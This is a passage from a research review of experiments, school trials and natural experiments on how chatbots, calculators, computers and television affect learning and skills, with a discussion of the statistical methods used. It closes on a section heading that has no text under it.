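Camerer's team repeated a different experiment from the one about saving, although people often describe their result as the failure of the Google effect. In the experiment they repeated, people answered hard trivia questions and then named the colours in which words appeared on a screen. Sparrow's volunteers were slower when the word related to computers, as if the questions had made them think of looking up the answer. Camerer's volunteers were not slower, and a separate replication by Guido Hesselmann in 2020 found no conclusive evidence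 for the effect either.

The result about saving has held up better, under certain conditions. In 2021 Schooler and Storm found that people remember saved information less well than deleted information if they have reason to think the saving is reliable. Storm had earlier found a benefit: people who saved one file before studying a second remembered the second one better. In a 2024 meta-analysis, Gong and Yang found support for a broader link between heavy internet searching and memory, which was stronger on phones than on computers.

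These findings don't show a loss of ability. It is sensible not to memorise a saved file, and Sparrow's volunteers remembered more when they thought the file would be deleted. An experiment this short couldn't have shown whether twenty years of searching weakens memory itself.

### Fractions, code and essays with AI

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of the short AI experiments, with 1,222 American adults recruited online. Of these, 354 worked through 15 fraction problems, starting with ones like 5/6 − 1/3 and getting harder. For the first 12, about half had the chatbot GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had already given it each problem and its solution, so people could get the answer just by typing "answer?". Then the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone.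 People who had used the version with AI solved 57% of those three and skipped 20%, while people who had worked alone throughout solved 74% and skipped 11%.

This 17-point gap is probably much too large, for a reason that Liu and colleagues point out. They excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, on the grounds that such people couldn't do basic fractions, but people with a chatbot could pass that test by copying its answers. The exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. If weak solvers were equally common in both groups, about 44 of them were still in the AI group. If those 44 solved 15% of the final problems, the rest of the AI group must have solved about 70%, and the gap between people of similar ability would be 4 points.

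Liu and colleagues ran the experiment again with 667 people and fixed this by using a short test at the start to decide whom to exclude. They also gave the control group a sidebar of worked solutions that everyone had already seen, so that both groups had something taken away before the final problems. The AI group solved 71% of those problems and the control group 77%, a statistically significant difference that amounts to one more missed problem for every five or six people. The difference in skipping (10% against 7%) could easily be due to chance, so this better-controlled fractions experiment only weakly supports the claim about persistence in the paper's title. A third experiment, with 168 people in the final sample, used reading comprehension questions and found larger gaps. The AI group solved 76% of the questions and skipped 8%, while the control group solved 89% and skipped 1%.

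In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied how people learn a new programming library. They did the study at Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools. They gave 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, up to 35 minutes for two tasks that needed it. Half had an AI assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged about 50% and the control group about 67%, a difference of 0.74 SD. The AI group wasn't significantly faster at the tasks.

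With 26 people in each group, the true difference could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3 SD. A pilot with 20 people had found a difference of 1.7 SD. Shen and Tamkin expected this estimate to be inflated, so they assumed half of it when planning the main study, which found an even smaller difference.

The best-known study is probably *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, released in 2025 by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab. They had 54 people write essays over three sessions while wearing caps that recorded their brain activity. A third used ChatGPT, a third used a search engine and a third used neither. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connections between brain regions. After the first session, 15 of its 18 members couldn't correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just written, compared with two in each of the other groups.

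In "Your Brain on ChatGPT", people who wrote essays with ChatGPT remembered them poorly and had lower brain activity while writing. Both results are to be expected when a chatbot does the writing, and they are little evidence of whether people can still write without one. The fourth session is more relevant to skill, because people who had been using ChatGPT then wrote without it. Their brain activity was weaker than that of people who had practised writing unaided. However, only 18 people came back for that session, nine in each group, so a difference would have to be about 1 SD to be statistically significant. The former ChatGPT users were also writing unaided in the laboratory for the first time, while the people they were compared with had done it three times.

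#### A trial in which AI helped

The trial by Contractor and Reyes found the opposite. With proctors in the room, 211 undergraduates had 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it. Students who were allowed AI scored 0.28 SD higher on a test taken without it immediately afterwards and 0.21 SD higher a week later, though the second difference just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.068). The essays they wrote unaided in the second session were also 0.24 SD better, though this estimate is also uncertain.

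Cheating may account for part of the immediate gain, since students in the AI group were more likely to break the rules on the first test. The gain falls to 0.15 SD when students who admitted cheating are excluded, but only to 0.24 SD when those caught by proctors are excluded. Nobody was caught cheating or admitted to it in the second session, so cheating is less of a concern for the later result.

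The table shows the differences between the AI group and the control group on tests without AI, leaving out Liu's flawed first experiment.

| Experiment | Work with AI | When tested | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, fractions | 11 problems | At once | −0.20 SD |
| Liu and colleagues, reading | 5 problems | At once | −0.42 SD |
| Shen and Tamkin | Up to 35 minutes of coding | At once | −0.74 SD |
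| Contractor and Reyes | Up to 35 minutes of study and writing | At once | +0.28 SD |
| Contractor and Reyes | Same | A week later | +0.21 SD |

### Why the results point both ways

The results depend partly on whether the AI gave people answers or explanations. Liu's chatbot had the answers available, and 61% of the people given it in the second experiment said they used it mainly to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while people who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group.

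But people chose how to use the AI, so comparisons between different kinds of users are open to selection effects. People who had the chatbot but said they never used it had a solve rate of 89%, compared with 77% in the control group, although neither group had help. An unused chatbot can't have taught them fractions, so they were presumably better at fractions or keener to do them. The people who asked for answers may have been worse at fractions or less interested. The groups had scored about the same on the initial test, but it had only three easy problems and would have missed many differences between them.

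Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of their programmers and sorted the AI users into six styles. Seven people asked only conceptual questions and averaged 65% on the quiz. Four had the AI write everything and averaged 39%, and four who kept asking it to fix or check their code averaged 24%. The two people who had the AI write the code and then questioned it until they understood it scored highest, at 86%. The groups in Contractor and Reyes's trial are small too. Only 9% of the students who used AI, about six people, simply had it do the work, and the finding that such students' gains faded is based on those few.

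Better evidence comes from experiments in which researchers, not participants, decide how people use the tool. Contractor and Reyes found six of these. In four, pushing learners towards explanations, hints or their own notes raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 SD. One of the four is the school trial by Bastani and colleagues, which compared a chatbot that gave answers with one that gave hints. In the other two experiments, the push made no clear difference to scores. So how people use the tool probably matters, but the size of the effect varies widely.

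#### What the test asks for

The result also depends on which group has had more practice at what the test asks for. Liu's control group spent the session solving fractions and then did better on a test of fractions. Contractor and Reyes's AI group spent more of its time reading and searching, and did better on a test of facts and concepts. Shen and Tamkin's control group ran into more errors and had to fix them, and it did better on the test, with the largest gap on questions about debugging.

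None of the AI experiments tested whether the effect carries over to unrelated skills. The research on games suggests that it mostly wouldn't. If a year of practice with digits does nothing for consonants, then giving up practice at fractions probably does nothing to a person's reading. A general decline would need a general cause, and Liu and colleagues suggest that people may lose patience with working alone. After a chatbot has finished several tasks in seconds, working alone feels slower and harder than before, so people give up sooner and hand more work to the chatbot, which makes working alone feel harder still. This could happen in every subject, but their evidence so far is the skip rates, which are mixed.

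#### Delay, effort and expectations

The delay before testing also matters, but it doesn't explain why some studies find gains and others find losses. André Barcaui (2025) gave undergraduates a surprise test 45 days after they had studied with or without ChatGPT, and the ChatGPT group did worse. Contractor and Reyes found a gain after a week. Both tests came well after people had stopped using the tool.

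Liu's participants earned the same however many problems they solved, and the researchers told them so. Contractor and Reyes gave students a lottery ticket for each correct answer, with thirty prizes of $100. Someone who earns nothing extra for correct answers and has just lost access to a chatbot has little reason to work through a three-step fraction problem by hand, but might do it without difficulty in an exam.

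Boot's objection about expectations applies especially to AI, because people know when they have a chatbot. Contractor and Reyes asked students how AI had affected their test scores, or would have. Those who had worked without it guessed that it would have raised their score in the second session by 25.5 percentage points, but the actual effect was 3.9 points. People who think they have been denied something that valuable might try less hard, making AI look better than it is, or try harder to compensate, making it look worse.

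Some control groups also use AI secretly. In Shen and Tamkin's first online pilot, 35% of people in the group without AI used it anyway, and about 25% did in the next pilot, even after a stricter warning. They then moved to a platform where they could record people's screens. Liu's participants also worked online, and the researchers only asked the control group not to use AI. If some of them secretly used a chatbot, they would still have had it for the last three problems, when the AI group had just lost access to AI, and the results would exaggerate the harm.

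Publication bias is harder to predict here than it was with games. Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 other experiments in which people learned with AI and then took a test without it, and found an average gain of 0.19 SD. If disappointing results tend to go unpublished, that figure is too high. But a result showing that AI damages people's minds also gets plenty of attention, so the studies most likely to go unpublished may be those that found no effect. Published gains and losses would then both look larger than they really are.

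### Disruption and lost ability

A person who has driven an automatic car for a month may stall a manual one at the first traffic light and be fine by the third. People who lose a chatbot in the middle of a task may have the same sort of trouble. Let $G(t)$ be the gap in unaided scores between people who had the tool and people who never did, at time $t$ after the tool is taken away. A simple way to write it is

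$$G(t) = L + D\,e^{-t/\tau}$$

where $L$ is the ability that people have lost or failed to gain, $D$ is the disruption at the moment of withdrawal, and $\tau$ is how long the disruption takes to wear off. A test given at once measures $L + D$. Liu's second fractions experiment found a gap of 6 percentage points, which could be all $L$, all $D$ or a mixture. Only further tests, spaced out over days or weeks, would show which. Liu and colleagues say that they don't know whether the effect lasts even for hours.

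In this case most of the effect is probably due to disruption, lack of warm-up or lack of effort. The participants were adults who had learned fractions at school, and 15 minutes with a chatbot can't have erased that. The final test had only three problems, so a participant who started badly and missed the first one lost a third of the marks.

Shen and Tamkin's result is harder to explain as disruption. Their programmers had never used Trio, so they had no earlier ability to recover, and the quiz was a new kind of task for everyone. The AI group seems to have learned less, which makes this a small case of never-skilling. The difference between the groups may not last, because a programmer who needed Trio at work would learn more of it, and the control group would forget some of what it knew.

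The later tests by Contractor and Reyes are free of disruption, since a week had passed. But the immediate gain from AI was only about a quarter of the 1.02 SD that the control group gained from a single 35-minute study session.

### From minutes to years

The effects of single chatbot sessions can't simply add up. If each session lowered a student's score by 0.2 SD and the losses accumulated, one session per school day would lower scores by an impossible 36 SD in a 180-day year. People recover between sessions and practise in other ways, and some learn to use the tool better. A study of a generation has to measure how much of each session's effect remains after all this, which an experiment that ends after 15 minutes can't do.

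Short experiments with a few hundred people can detect only large, immediate effects, which are the most likely to be temporary. They would not detect a small effect that accumulates over time. To have a good chance of detecting a loss of 0.01 SD, an experiment would need about 160,000 people in each group.

The participants had also all learned to read, write and calculate before they had a chatbot. Liu recruited adults online, most of Shen and Tamkin's participants had been programming for at least seven years, and Contractor and Reyes studied students with a mean grade of 3.68 out of 4 at a selective college. Experiments on adults can't show whether a child who always has a chatbot learns those skills equally well.

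Contractor and Reyes also gave both groups the same study time, and most students used nearly all of it. At home, a student can use AI to finish in ten minutes and spend the other 25 on something else, so the student could learn more per minute but less in total. For this reason, Contractor and Reyes don't claim that widespread use of AI will raise learning overall.

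## Randomised trials in schools and homes

Trials in schools and homes assign people at random, as laboratory experiments do, but run for weeks or years while participants live their ordinary lives. A child can use a tool for a whole term and then take an exam without it, which is much closer to what researchers need to study a generation. But researchers have less control, because some participants get the same technology elsewhere, ignore what they are given, or move away before the last test.

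### Calculators

Calculators are the closest precedent for AI assistance, because they take over a step that students would otherwise practise. Researchers have tested calculators in classrooms since about 1970. In a 2004 review, Tom Loveless of the Brookings Institution counted more than 120 studies comparing students who used calculators with students who learned the same mathematics without them.

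Some of these studies let the calculator group use calculators on the final test, and others did not. Ray Hembree analysed the two kinds of test separately in 1984, and he and Donald Dessart published the results in a journal in 1986. *Effects of Hand-Held Calculators on Precollege Students in Mathematics Classes* (Ellington, 2000) reports that Hembree pooled 79 studies from 1969 to 1982. On tests with calculators, students of low and average ability who had learned with them did better at both computation and problem solving.

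On tests without calculators, average students who had learned with them did better than students who had never had one, and students of high or low ability did about as well. The exception was fourth grade (ages nine to ten in the United States), where students who had used calculators were worse at computation on paper.

Aimee Ellington then pooled 53 newer studies, from 1984 to 2000, and published a version of the work in a journal in 2003. She concluded that calculators do not hinder students' skills and may improve them, but the averages varied with students' ability and with whether the test allowed calculators. When computation tests allowed calculators, low-ability students who had learned with them scored 0.51 SD higher than the control group, and mixed-ability classes scored 0.32 SD higher. Without calculators, low-ability students were still 0.30 SD ahead, but mixed-ability classes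 were only 0.08 SD ahead, which could be chance, and high-ability students were about 0.3 SD behind.

Ellington did not treat that last figure as a reliable estimate, because the studies behind it disagreed too much. She did mention the possibility that calculators had held back able students' paper-and-pencil skills. Graphing calculators were associated with a loss of 0.27 SD in computation on paper. That loss was statistically significant, but two more studies finding no effect would have made it non-significant.

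#### Why the trials did not settle the dispute

Critics of calculators in schools mostly worried that young children would never properly learn arithmetic, but the trials provided little evidence about this age group. Loveless noted that fewer than 20% of Ellington's studies included children in fourth grade or below, the years when schools teach basic arithmetic. Hembree had hardly any data on children younger than eight. Ellington combined kindergarten to fifth grade and found an average effect on paper-and-pencil skills of 0.07 SD, which was not significant. An average over six school years could easily hide a loss in one of them, like the one Hembree had found in fourth grade.

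The trials were also short. In 2008 the National Mathematics Advisory Panel's *Final Report*, written for the US government, accepted only 11 calculator studies as rigorous enough to include, and only one was less than 20 years old. These studies showed little or no effect on calculation, problem solving or understanding over up to a year. The panel concluded that nobody had adequately studied the use of calculators over several years from an early age.

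Hardly any studies tested the students again later. Ellington found only a few results on whether students retained basic skills, and these averaged −0.14 SD on tests without calculators, which was not distinguishable from zero. She found no usable data on how well students retained problem-solving skills when tested without a calculator.

Some calculator projects ran for years. According to Cambridge Mathematics (2017), a project in England found no clear long-term effect on pupils' later results, although pupils in the project were more likely than others to work things out in their heads. A project in Australian primary schools found that pupils had a better grasp of number, especially place value. But good comparisons were scarce. Many children had calculators at home, probably more often in better-off families, so control groups could not reliably show what happens without them.

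The studies also taught both groups the same curriculum, so that only the calculator differed. In ordinary schools, the curriculum changed too. Ellington describes a 1981 review reporting that teachers with calculators in class were more selective about which paper-and-pencil skills their students had to master. If that lowered arithmetic skills across the country, these trials could not have detected it.

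The debate over calculators in schools remained unsettled for decades. In 1987 the Los Angeles Times' *Educators Adding Up Benefits of Calculators* reported that the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics wanted calculators in every class from first grade, while some parents and teachers feared that children would never learn to add and subtract. More than two decades later, the Department for Education's *Use of calculators in primary schools to be reviewed* announced a review in England. It noted that one in five 11-year-olds had missed the expected level in mathematics, and that most of the top schools inspectors had visited introduced calculators only at the very end of primary school.

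*EEF publishes new review of evidence on Maths teaching*, from the Education Endowment Foundation, an English charity that funds school trials, recommends that primary pupils use calculators regularly but not every day. The advice is sensible, but it is partly a guess about what daily use from the age of six would do.

### Consoles, home computers and laptops

Weis and Cerankosky (2010), in *Effects of Video-Game Ownership on Young Boys' Academic and Behavioral Functioning*, recruited 64 boys who had no video games at home and promised each a console for taking part in a study of child development. Half got the console at once and the other half four months later, after a second round of tests.

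The boys who had the console spent more time playing and less on schoolwork after school, and their reading and writing scores were lower at the end of the four months. Teachers also reported that they had more trouble learning. *Video Games, School Achievement, and Your Child* (UF/IFAS, University of Florida, 2013) notes, however, that neither parents nor teachers saw more behavioural problems. A console doesn't do a child's reading for him, so the lower scores probably came from spending less time on schoolwork.

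The families were well chosen. According to Medical Xpress' *Game on?* (2010), the boys were aged six to nine and their parents had already been thinking of buying a console, so they were the sort of children who would get one outside a trial. The promise of a free console also gave the control families a reason not to buy one in the meantime. But with only 32 boys in each group, the published effects may well be exaggerated. And because every boy had a console after four months, the study could not show whether the gap would last.

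In 2013 Robert Fairlie and Jonathan Robinson published a trial of home computers in California. It included 1,123 students in grades 6 to 10, roughly ages 11 to 16, none of whom had a computer at home. Half of them got a free one at the start of the study, and the rest got one after the school year ended. The students with home computers spent about two and a half hours a week more on a computer than the control group. By the end of the year, the two groups' grades, test scores and attendance were no different, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out even modest effects in either direction.

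Only one of these trials, in Peru, covered most of a childhood. It tested One Laptop per Child, a programme that gave children in more than 40 countries their own small, cheap laptops. Researchers randomly assigned primary schools in rural Peru to receive the laptops or not. The first evaluation found no effect on achievement or enrolment after 15 months, according to VoxDev's *One Laptop Per Child*, a summary by the researchers. Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues (2025) later re-examined the data in *Laptops in the Long Run*.

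The follow-up covers 531 schools and ten years. Cueto and colleagues found that the laptops had no significant effect on students' academic performance in secondary school, on whether they finished primary or secondary school, or on whether they went to university. Students with laptops became better at using computers but did no better on tests of cognitive skills. The researchers also found some evidence that these students moved up to the next grade more slowly.

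The Peruvian researchers followed the schools as well as the students. The Inter-American Development Bank's *Do Children Benefit from Personal Laptops in the Long Run* charts the effect on second-graders' mathematics and reading for each year from 2009 to 2016. Each year's second-graders were new children in the same schools, so the charts would show an effect that grew as teachers got used to the laptops. Because whole schools were randomly assigned, the comparison also includes some spillovers that a trial of individual students would miss, such as changes in how a teacher runs the class.

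However, the trial measured the effect of delivering laptops. Teachers had some training but made little use of the laptops in class, so the result does not show that using a computer every day for ten years has no effect.

Software designed to teach has done better than hardware alone. Contractor and Reyes report that earlier research found wider access to computers and the internet does not consistently raise achievement, while programs that adjust to each student's level look more promising, particularly in mathematics. Even these programs tend to do worse in ordinary use. The National Mathematics Advisory Panel found mostly positive studies of instructional software, but also one large national trial in which tutorial software had no significant effect under typical conditions.

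### Trials of AI tutors

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known school trial of AI, held in a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. The trial assigned nearly 1,000 students by class to three groups for four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each session the teacher went over a topic, the students practised, and then everyone took a test without any help. During practice, one group had an ordinary chat interface to GPT-4, a second had a version that gave hints, written with teachers, instead of answers, and the control group had only books and notes.

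KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more of the practice problems correctly than the control group but scored 17% worse on the test. Students with the hint-giving tutor solved 127% more practice problems correctly and did about as well as the control group on the test.

These percentages are relative, so 17% worse means a score of about 50 when the control group scores 60. Contractor and Reyes report that students with the hint-giving tutor beat those with the ordinary chatbot by 0.18 standard deviations on the test. The tutor group matched the control group, so the ordinary chatbot probably lowered scores by about 0.18 standard deviations, close to what Liu's team found in their second fractions experiment.

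The most useful result in the Turkish trial may be that students with the hint-giving tutor more than doubled their practice scores but learned no more than students with a textbook. Anyone judging the tutor by the practice work, as a teacher marking homework might, would have thought it very successful. Knowledge at Wharton, a magazine from the business school where some of the researchers work, reports that students who used AI, even the high achievers, also overestimated how much they had learned.

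The trial was short, with four sessions totalling six hours. Students took each test in the same session as the practice, so some of the 17% gap could come from the disruption of losing the tool a few minutes earlier. The chatbot was also often wrong, which current models rarely are in school mathematics. Better answers might teach students more, or make copying more tempting.

#### A university course with staggered access

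*Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough* (Chen, Judicke and colleagues, 2026) tested GPTutor in a proof-based undergraduate course on discrete mathematics at a large American university. GPTutor has a chatbot that asks questions and gives partial hints, and a separate tool that comments on proofs students have drafted. The researchers randomly assigned 155 students to get GPTutor after either the first or the second midterm exam, and 145 of them completed the study.

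While only the first group had GPTutor, its homework scores were 2.7 points (0.23 SD) higher than the other group's. The gap disappeared once everybody had access. On the second midterm, which students took without AI, the group with GPTutor scored 2.3 points lower, which could easily be chance. The reported significance level implies that the data are compatible with effects ranging from a loss of about five points to a gain of just under one. Chen and colleagues are right that the homework gain did not carry over to the exam, but the study is too small to show that GPTutor was harmless.

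Both groups had had access to GPTutor for a while by the third midterm, so that exam compared longer with shorter access. The difference was again not significant. Within the two groups, students who sent the chatbot more messages did worse on the third midterm, even after adjusting for their earlier results. Chen and colleagues warn that struggling students may both use the chatbot more and do worse. Students with less confidence in their ability did use it more.

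GPTutor's chatbot also refused to give answers in all 80 conversations that the researchers checked. Students could still get answers elsewhere, because the course let them use any outside tool except in exams.

#### Trials that found gains

Some longer trials have found that students who used AI for weeks or months then did better on tests taken without it. In a 2024 World Bank trial in Nigeria, secondary school students used Microsoft Copilot in teacher-guided after-school English classes twice a week for six weeks. Contractor and Reyes report in their review that, among the trial's 759 students, those given AI gained 0.24 SD in English and 0.21 SD on the school's regular end-of-term exam. The exam gain is more impressive because the exam covered material well beyond the AI sessions and the students were back in their usual setting.

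The control group in the Nigerian trial had no extra classes. The students with Copilot got 18 more hours of English with a teacher in the room, and some of their gain would probably have come without any AI. Structured tutoring by people raises scores by 0.29 SD on average, according to a review that Contractor and Reyes cite. The trial is good evidence that a well-run after-school programme using AI works, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the AI.

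The same problem affects an evaluation in Ghana, where Owen Henkel and colleagues (2024) studied Rori, a mathematics tutor that children talk to on WhatsApp. About 1,000 children in grades 3 to 9 took part. For eight months, one group had two half-hour sessions a week with Rori on top of normal lessons, and gained 0.37 SD more than the other group. The researchers called their results preliminary. Even if the whole gain came from the extra hour of practice a week, Rori provided that practice cheaply in schools that might not have found anyone else to do it.

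Other long trials give AI to everyone and compare different versions. In a 12-week chess course, Poulidis and colleagues (2025) compared an AI that offered tips at moments the system chose with one that also gave help on request, and the students who could request help improved less. In a high school Python course, Chung and colleagues (2026) found that students did better on the final exam when an AI tutor chose problems to suit each student than when the same tutor used a fixed list. These trials are helpful for designing tutors, but they can't show whether either group ended up more or less skilled than students with no AI.

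Students in all these trials used AI in ways that teachers or designers had planned, but most children use it on their own at home. Contractor and Reyes describe a study of Chinese secondary students by Strömberg and colleagues (2026), which found that students who used AI scored lower on exams, mainly those who finished their homework fastest. Students who used AI but took as long over their homework as everyone else scored the same as students without it. The students chose how quickly to work, so the fast finishers may have been less interested in school to begin with. Still, the pattern fits the idea that AI does most harm when it shortens the time spent on a task.

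### When people ignore the offer or find their own

Some people who are offered a tool in a trial never use it. Dropping them from the analysis would reintroduce selection bias, so researchers usually compare everyone who was offered the tool with everyone who was not. The difference in their average outcomes is the intention-to-treat effect. This is often the right number for a government deciding whether to hand out laptops or chatbots, because the government can offer them but can't make people use them.

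To estimate the effect of use itself, researchers divide by the difference in use between the groups:

$$\text{effect of use} = \frac{\text{intention-to-treat effect}}{p_1 - p_0}$$

Here $p_1$ is the share of the offered group that used the tool and $p_0$ is the share of the control group that used it anyway. In the experiment by Contractor and Reyes, allowing AI raised its use by about 66 percentage points, so the immediate gain of 0.28 SD becomes 0.42 SD, close to the 0.41 SD they report for actual use. The method assumes that the offer affects students only by getting them to use the tool.

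Control groups that use the tool anyway are a much bigger problem outside the laboratory. Suppose a trial offers an AI tutor to half of a school's students, and 90% of them use AI. Suppose 62% of the control group uses it too, the same share as in RAND's homework survey. If using AI lowers scores by 0.20 SD, the expected difference between the groups is only 0.20 × 0.28, or about 0.06 SD, and most school trials would miss an effect that small. Dividing the estimate by 0.28 corrects it to 0.20 SD on average, but also makes the uncertainty 3.6 times as large.

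The corrected figure measures the effect on students who use AI only because a trial offered it to them. Students who would have used AI anyway use it in both groups, so they add nothing to the comparison. In 2026 the students who start only because of a trial are late adopters, while researchers studying a generation would be mostly interested in heavy users.

The Turkish researchers kept AI away from the control group by running the whole trial inside supervised lessons, but this limited exposure to six hours. Chen's team let students work as they normally would for part of a semester, and ended up comparing students who had GPTutor and perhaps ChatGPT with students who had only ChatGPT. A trial that ran for years would probably struggle to keep AI away from its control group. The California trial worked because, at the time, students without a computer at home could not simply use a phone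 instead.

### Losing participants

The longer a trial runs, the more people leave it. Contractor and Reyes lost 3% of their students in a week. Chen and colleagues lost 6% in part of a semester, four students from the group with early access and six from the other. If a trial lost 6.5% of its remaining participants every year, about half would be left after ten years.

Losing half the sample makes the results less precise, but the greater danger is that different sorts of people leave the two groups. Suppose leavers and stayers in the control group are alike, but the half of the AI group who leave would have scored 0.2 SD below the half who stay. The AI group's stayers would then score 0.1 SD above the average for the full group. The researchers would find a gain of 0.1 SD from AI, worth about half a year of school on the PISA scale, even if AI had done nothing. This could easily happen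 if, for instance, students who have come to rely on a chatbot dread a test without it and stop turning up.

Researchers can check whether the participants who dropped out of each group had similar scores at the start. This helps, but it can't rule out differences that developed later, which are what a study of skill loss is meant to detect. The ten-year study in Peru relied largely on government records of grades, school completion and university enrolment, which cover students whether or not they would answer a researcher's questions. Its findings about computer and cognitive skills came from a survey, so the researchers had to find the students again.

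### Eight months and a childhood

The evaluation of Rori in Ghana is among the longest of an AI tutor so far, but its eight months are only about 5% of thirteen years at school. The gap is even larger in hours of use. Students in the Turkish trial had about six hours with AI, those in Nigeria about 18 and those in Ghana perhaps 30. A child who uses AI for half an hour a day from the age of nine to eighteen will spend more than 1,600 hours with it.

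AI products change so fast that a ten-year trial of today's chatbot would end with findings about a product nobody had used for years. GPT-4 was the best model available when the Turkish trial began and is now long out of date. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) proposes quick randomised trials that schools run themselves as the technology develops. Its example is a trial comparing students' usual independent revision with Medly, an AI tutor for the science exams that English students take at sixteen. Quick trials are a good way for a school to decide which tutor to buy this year. But each one measures only a few weeks of use in a new group of students, so even fifty of them would not show how ten years of AI use affects a child.

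## Natural experiments with television, computers and the internet

A natural experiment treats an accident of timing, place or rule as if it had assigned people at random. For example, if one city gets television in 1948 and another has to wait until 1954 because a regulator is redrawing its frequency maps, researchers can later compare the children who grew up in each. Such accidents can affect whole cities for years, which very few trials do. They have produced the strongest evidence, most of it about television, on whether earlier technologies changed the skills of people who grew up with them.

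### The American licence freeze

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American broadcasters, first allowed full commercial television in July 1941. Within a year the government banned new stations to save materials for the war. The FCC issued more than 100 licences between 1946 and 1948, but it had put stations so close together that their signals interfered. It stopped issuing licences in September 1948 while it revised where stations could go, and resumed in April 1952.

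*Preschool Television Viewing and Adolescent Test Scores* (Gentzkow and Shapiro 2007; journal version 2008) uses the later arrival of television in some parts of the country to study children. It groups the country's television markets by whether broadcasts began by 1948, between 1949 and 1951, or in 1952 or later. Families bought sets quickly once broadcasts began. Among people who had finished high school, the share with a television rose from 8% in 1949 to 82% in 1955. In 1950, no more than 1% of households owned a set in places still waiting for a station, but most of these places had caught up by 1960.

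The test scores came from the Coleman Study, a government survey of American schools in autumn 1965, mainly about racial inequality. Gentzkow and Shapiro used the results of more than 300,000 pupils in grades 6, 9 and 12, most of them born in 1954, 1951 and 1948. By 1965, how much pupils watched no longer clearly depended on when television had reached their city, so any effect of that date on their scores must have come from early childhood.

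#### Comparing age groups within a city

Suppose that watching television before starting school harms children. In a city where broadcasts began in 1954, the twelfth-graders of 1965 had reached the age of six without television, while the sixth-graders had had it all their lives. The older pupils should then do better for their grade than the younger ones. A city with television since 1948 should show no such pattern. The difference-in-differences estimate is the change in the late city minus the change in the early one:

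$$\text{DiD} = \left(\bar{Y}_{L,54} - \bar{Y}_{L,48}\right) - \left(\bar{Y}_{E,54} - \bar{Y}_{E,48}\right)$$

Here $\bar{Y}$ is a mean score, $L$ and $E$ stand for the late and early city, and 48 and 54 are years of birth. The table gives invented scores on a scale where one SD is 100 points. Assume that the older children in the late city had no television before school and that the other three groups each had it for four years.

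| Mean score (invented) | Early city, television from 1948 | Late city, television from 1954 |
|---|---|---|
| Born 1948 | 520 | 490 |
| Born 1954 | 515 | 493 |
| Change | −5 | +3 |

Four years of television raised scores by an estimated 3 − (−5) = 8 points, or 0.02 SD a year. Simpler comparisons give the wrong answer. Among older pupils, the early city is 30 points ahead, but early cities were also bigger and richer. In the late city, younger pupils are only 3 points ahead of older ones, which understates the gain because scores fell by 5 points in the early city, where exposure to television did not change.

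The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without television the gap between older and younger children would have been the same in both cities. If the late city's schools were improving faster, and its younger pupils would have gained 8 points on the early city's anyway, then television had no effect. Researchers cannot test this assumption directly because they cannot observe what would have happened without television. Price and Dahl (2012), in *Using Natural Experiments to Study the Impact of Media on the Family*, list the usual indirect checks. The technology should arrive before the outcome, and earlier outcomes should not predict who gets it. The groups should also have followed similar trends beforehand and have similar measurable characteristics.

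Gentzkow and Shapiro could not compare earlier scores, since the Coleman Study tested pupils only once. Instead, they checked whether children whose birth year and city gave them more television had different sorts of families or teachers, and found no significant link for either (p = 0.17 for families, p = 0.11 for teachers). These tests do not rule out a small imbalance. Markets with television before 1952 did have about five times as many people as the others and 24% higher incomes, because the FCC had handled the most populous markets first and advertisers preferred rich ones. Gentzkow and Shapiro controlled for population and income, and let the influence of each vary by grade.

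#### The estimate and its limits

The full analysis applies the same idea to all cities and grades at once:

$$Y_{gc} = \beta\,TV_{gc} + \delta_c + \gamma_g + \varepsilon_{gc}$$

$Y_{gc}$ is the mean score of grade $g$ in city $c$, and $TV_{gc}$ is the average number of years between the ages of two and six in which its pupils had a television at home. The term $\delta_c$ captures what is constant about a city, $\gamma_g$ captures what is common to a grade, and $\varepsilon_{gc}$ is everything else. Gentzkow and Shapiro calculated $TV_{gc}$ by adding up the share of households in the county that owned a television in each of the five years. If the shares were 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14%, the average child had 0.6 years of television. Families who bought televisions early probably differed from other families, so the estimate uses only the part of this exposure predicted by when local broadcasts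 began.

Gentzkow and Shapiro estimated that each extra year of preschool television raised test scores by about 0.02 SD. (Price and Dahl's article misprints this as 0.02% of an SD, a hundredth of the real figure.) The gain could easily be chance, but the data rule out losses greater than about 0.03 SD a year. Scores rose by 0.06 SD a year in reading and 0.07 SD in general knowledge, both borderline statistically significant, and fell by 0.018 SD in mathematics, which was far from significant. Gentzkow and Shapiro's earlier draft, *Does Television Rot Your Brain?* (2006), also found no harm to school completion or adult earnings, though these estimates were less precise.

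A loss of 0.03 SD a year is small compared with the gain from the Perry Preschool programme, an American trial with poor children, which raised later achievement by about 0.25 SD for each year of attendance. But over five preschool years the loss would add up to 0.15 SD, or about three-quarters of a school year on the rough PISA conversion, and the data can't exclude a loss of that size. The cities' different starting dates also changed children's exposure by only about a year on average. Twelfth-graders in late markets had had about 1.1 fewer years of preschool television than sixth-graders in the same markets. Any conclusion about a whole childhood of television is an extrapolation from that difference.

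Gentzkow and Shapiro also used the Coleman data to compare heavy viewers with light viewers directly, as early studies of television and attention did. Television appeared to raise scores when they controlled for race and parents' education but not family wealth, and to lower scores when they controlled for wealth but not family background. Both results were highly statistically significant.

### Commercial channels in Norway and Italy

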